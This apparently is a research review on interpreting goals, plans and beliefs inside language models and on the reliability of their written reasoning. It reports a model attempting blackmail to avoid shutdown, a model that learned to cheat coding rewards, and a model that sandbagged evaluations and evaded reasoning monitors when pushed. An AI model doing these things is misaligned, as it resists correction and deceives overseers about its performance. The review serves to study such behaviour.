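Each figure comes from 100 attempts using only five pairs of lines. Someone with only the probes would have concluded that all three models used a plan at the line break, and would have been wrong about two. Those two may follow a simpler rule: look back at the first line's last word when choosing a rhyme.

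But the patching doesn't prove that the models improvise, because Ma and Rui counted only the rhymes. A model that chose its final word as soon as it read "fright" could give the same figures. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also looks for effects on the words before the rhyme, and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models. It is therefore still unclear how common improvisation is.

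### Beliefs and plans in language models

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined the internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved towards a goal square on a grid. The team used probes to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from these activations, and the map usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. About 58% of the model's mistakes would have been correct moves on this map, so many of them could reflect a false belief about the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

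The interventions gave less support. Patching a single layer did not change the model's moves. They changed only when every layer was patched at once, either at the description of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing the description in every layer is close to showing the model a different grid, so that result doesn't establish that the decoded map guides its moves.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found clearer effects in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to output that word now or later. The words with the most active directions are those the model is ready to output, though it may never do so.

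When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8", and "spider" is active inside it although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6". Over 50 such questions, swapping the unspoken concept produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another test, the team split each unspoken concept's representation into a part made of these word directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the team held the word directions at their original values.

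Two examples come closer to planning and choice. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the team replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model before it wrote the line, the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. In the other example, the model had to repeat or switch its last choice after learning that the outcome had made it happy or sad. Exchanging the active words "repeat" and "switch" inside the model reversed its choice. This reversal is the right kind of evidence for a state that guides action, although the prompt had told the model to choose between those strategies.

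A model can rely on its internal direction for a word in one task and not in another. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They warn that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass these word directions, so a habit strengthened by training could be hard to detect by examining them.

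They also studied a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 reads that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "leverage" and "survival" became active, but so did "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for words that marked the scenario as artificial raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 in 180 runs to 13, though in most of the altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. This suggests that something like a belief that the scenario was a test had been restraining the model. The experiment doesn't show that "survival" was a goal, because the team didn't intervene on that word, and someone reading a thriller can think about blackmail without intending to commit it.

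Evidence from inside a network can also help trace where a disposition came from. Gurnee and colleagues examined successive copies of the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. After the model had trained on documents about reward hacks, but before any reinforcement learning, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already active at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests. Reinforcement learning strengthened this pattern, which the model had first learned from text, and later safety training partly weakened it.

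The same team then deliberately used training to create an internal cause of behavior. They taught Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task and asked for them, then tested it without asking. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, where 0 meant admitting the fabrication and 1 meant presenting it as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the ethics-related directions that had become more active raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. The trained model's greater honesty in this test therefore depended largely on those directions.

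### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Most claims about a language model's motives still rest on the reasoning it writes before acting. That reasoning is good evidence only if writing it helps produce the action, as it sometimes does. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active word directions, the model did much better on school mathematics problems if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They think the written steps replace what the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations. Smolin and Wilder found that models' probability estimates varied with the reasoning they had just written, which also suggests that the text affects the answer.

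In other cases, the model justifies a choice with written reasons that didn't cause it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the option it had previously rejected. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that option. Its argument can't have been the reason for the choice, because the researchers had made the choice themselves. Meanwhile, the word "BUT" was strongly active inside the model, though it never stated the objection.

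Written reasoning is therefore more reliable when a model can't do the task without writing. A model can make a simple choice in its activations alone, and the text may then leave out the reason or give a different one.

Monitoring models through their written reasoning may also be getting less reliable as models improve. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and took this to mean that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

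These results come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, so they show an ability rather than a motive. OpenAI also says Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But if the flagging relied partly on the model's written reasoning, some of that drop could be because its reasoning revealed less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading what a model writes.

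Changes in model design could make this more urgent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. They mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could not follow any of the models' reasoning steps.

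### Does the inside matter?

Someone who accepts Dennett's intentional stance may doubt that evidence from inside the network is necessary, because on his view successful prediction is enough to justify attributing a goal, whatever the probes find. A goal might also be spread so widely across a network that no single state represents it, so failing to find a goal in one place is weak evidence that there isn't one. The model on the grid, which changed its moves only when researchers patched every layer, could be an example.

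The best reply is that two mechanisms with the same training record can behave differently in situations that training didn't cover. Suppose a Sokoban player were a table listing the planning agent's move for every position in the training levels. If a wall appeared where none had appeared in training, the planner could look for another route, but the table would have no entry for that position. Bush and colleagues saw their agent revise its plans when walls appeared and disappeared.

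The example is consistent with Dennett's account of what a goal is. Behaviour in new situations is still behaviour, and he could stop describing the table as a planner once it failed. But developers who want to anticipate a failure may need to look inside, since their record of past behaviour can fit both mechanisms equally well.

Evidence from inside a network also has to generalise beyond the test that produced it. Claude's internal state for "Spanish" guided some of its answers but not others, so a state that steers a model in a researcher's test may not do so after release. Researchers can check this by finding a state in ordinary conversations, predicting what altering it will do in a situation that neither training nor the probe has covered, and then altering it.
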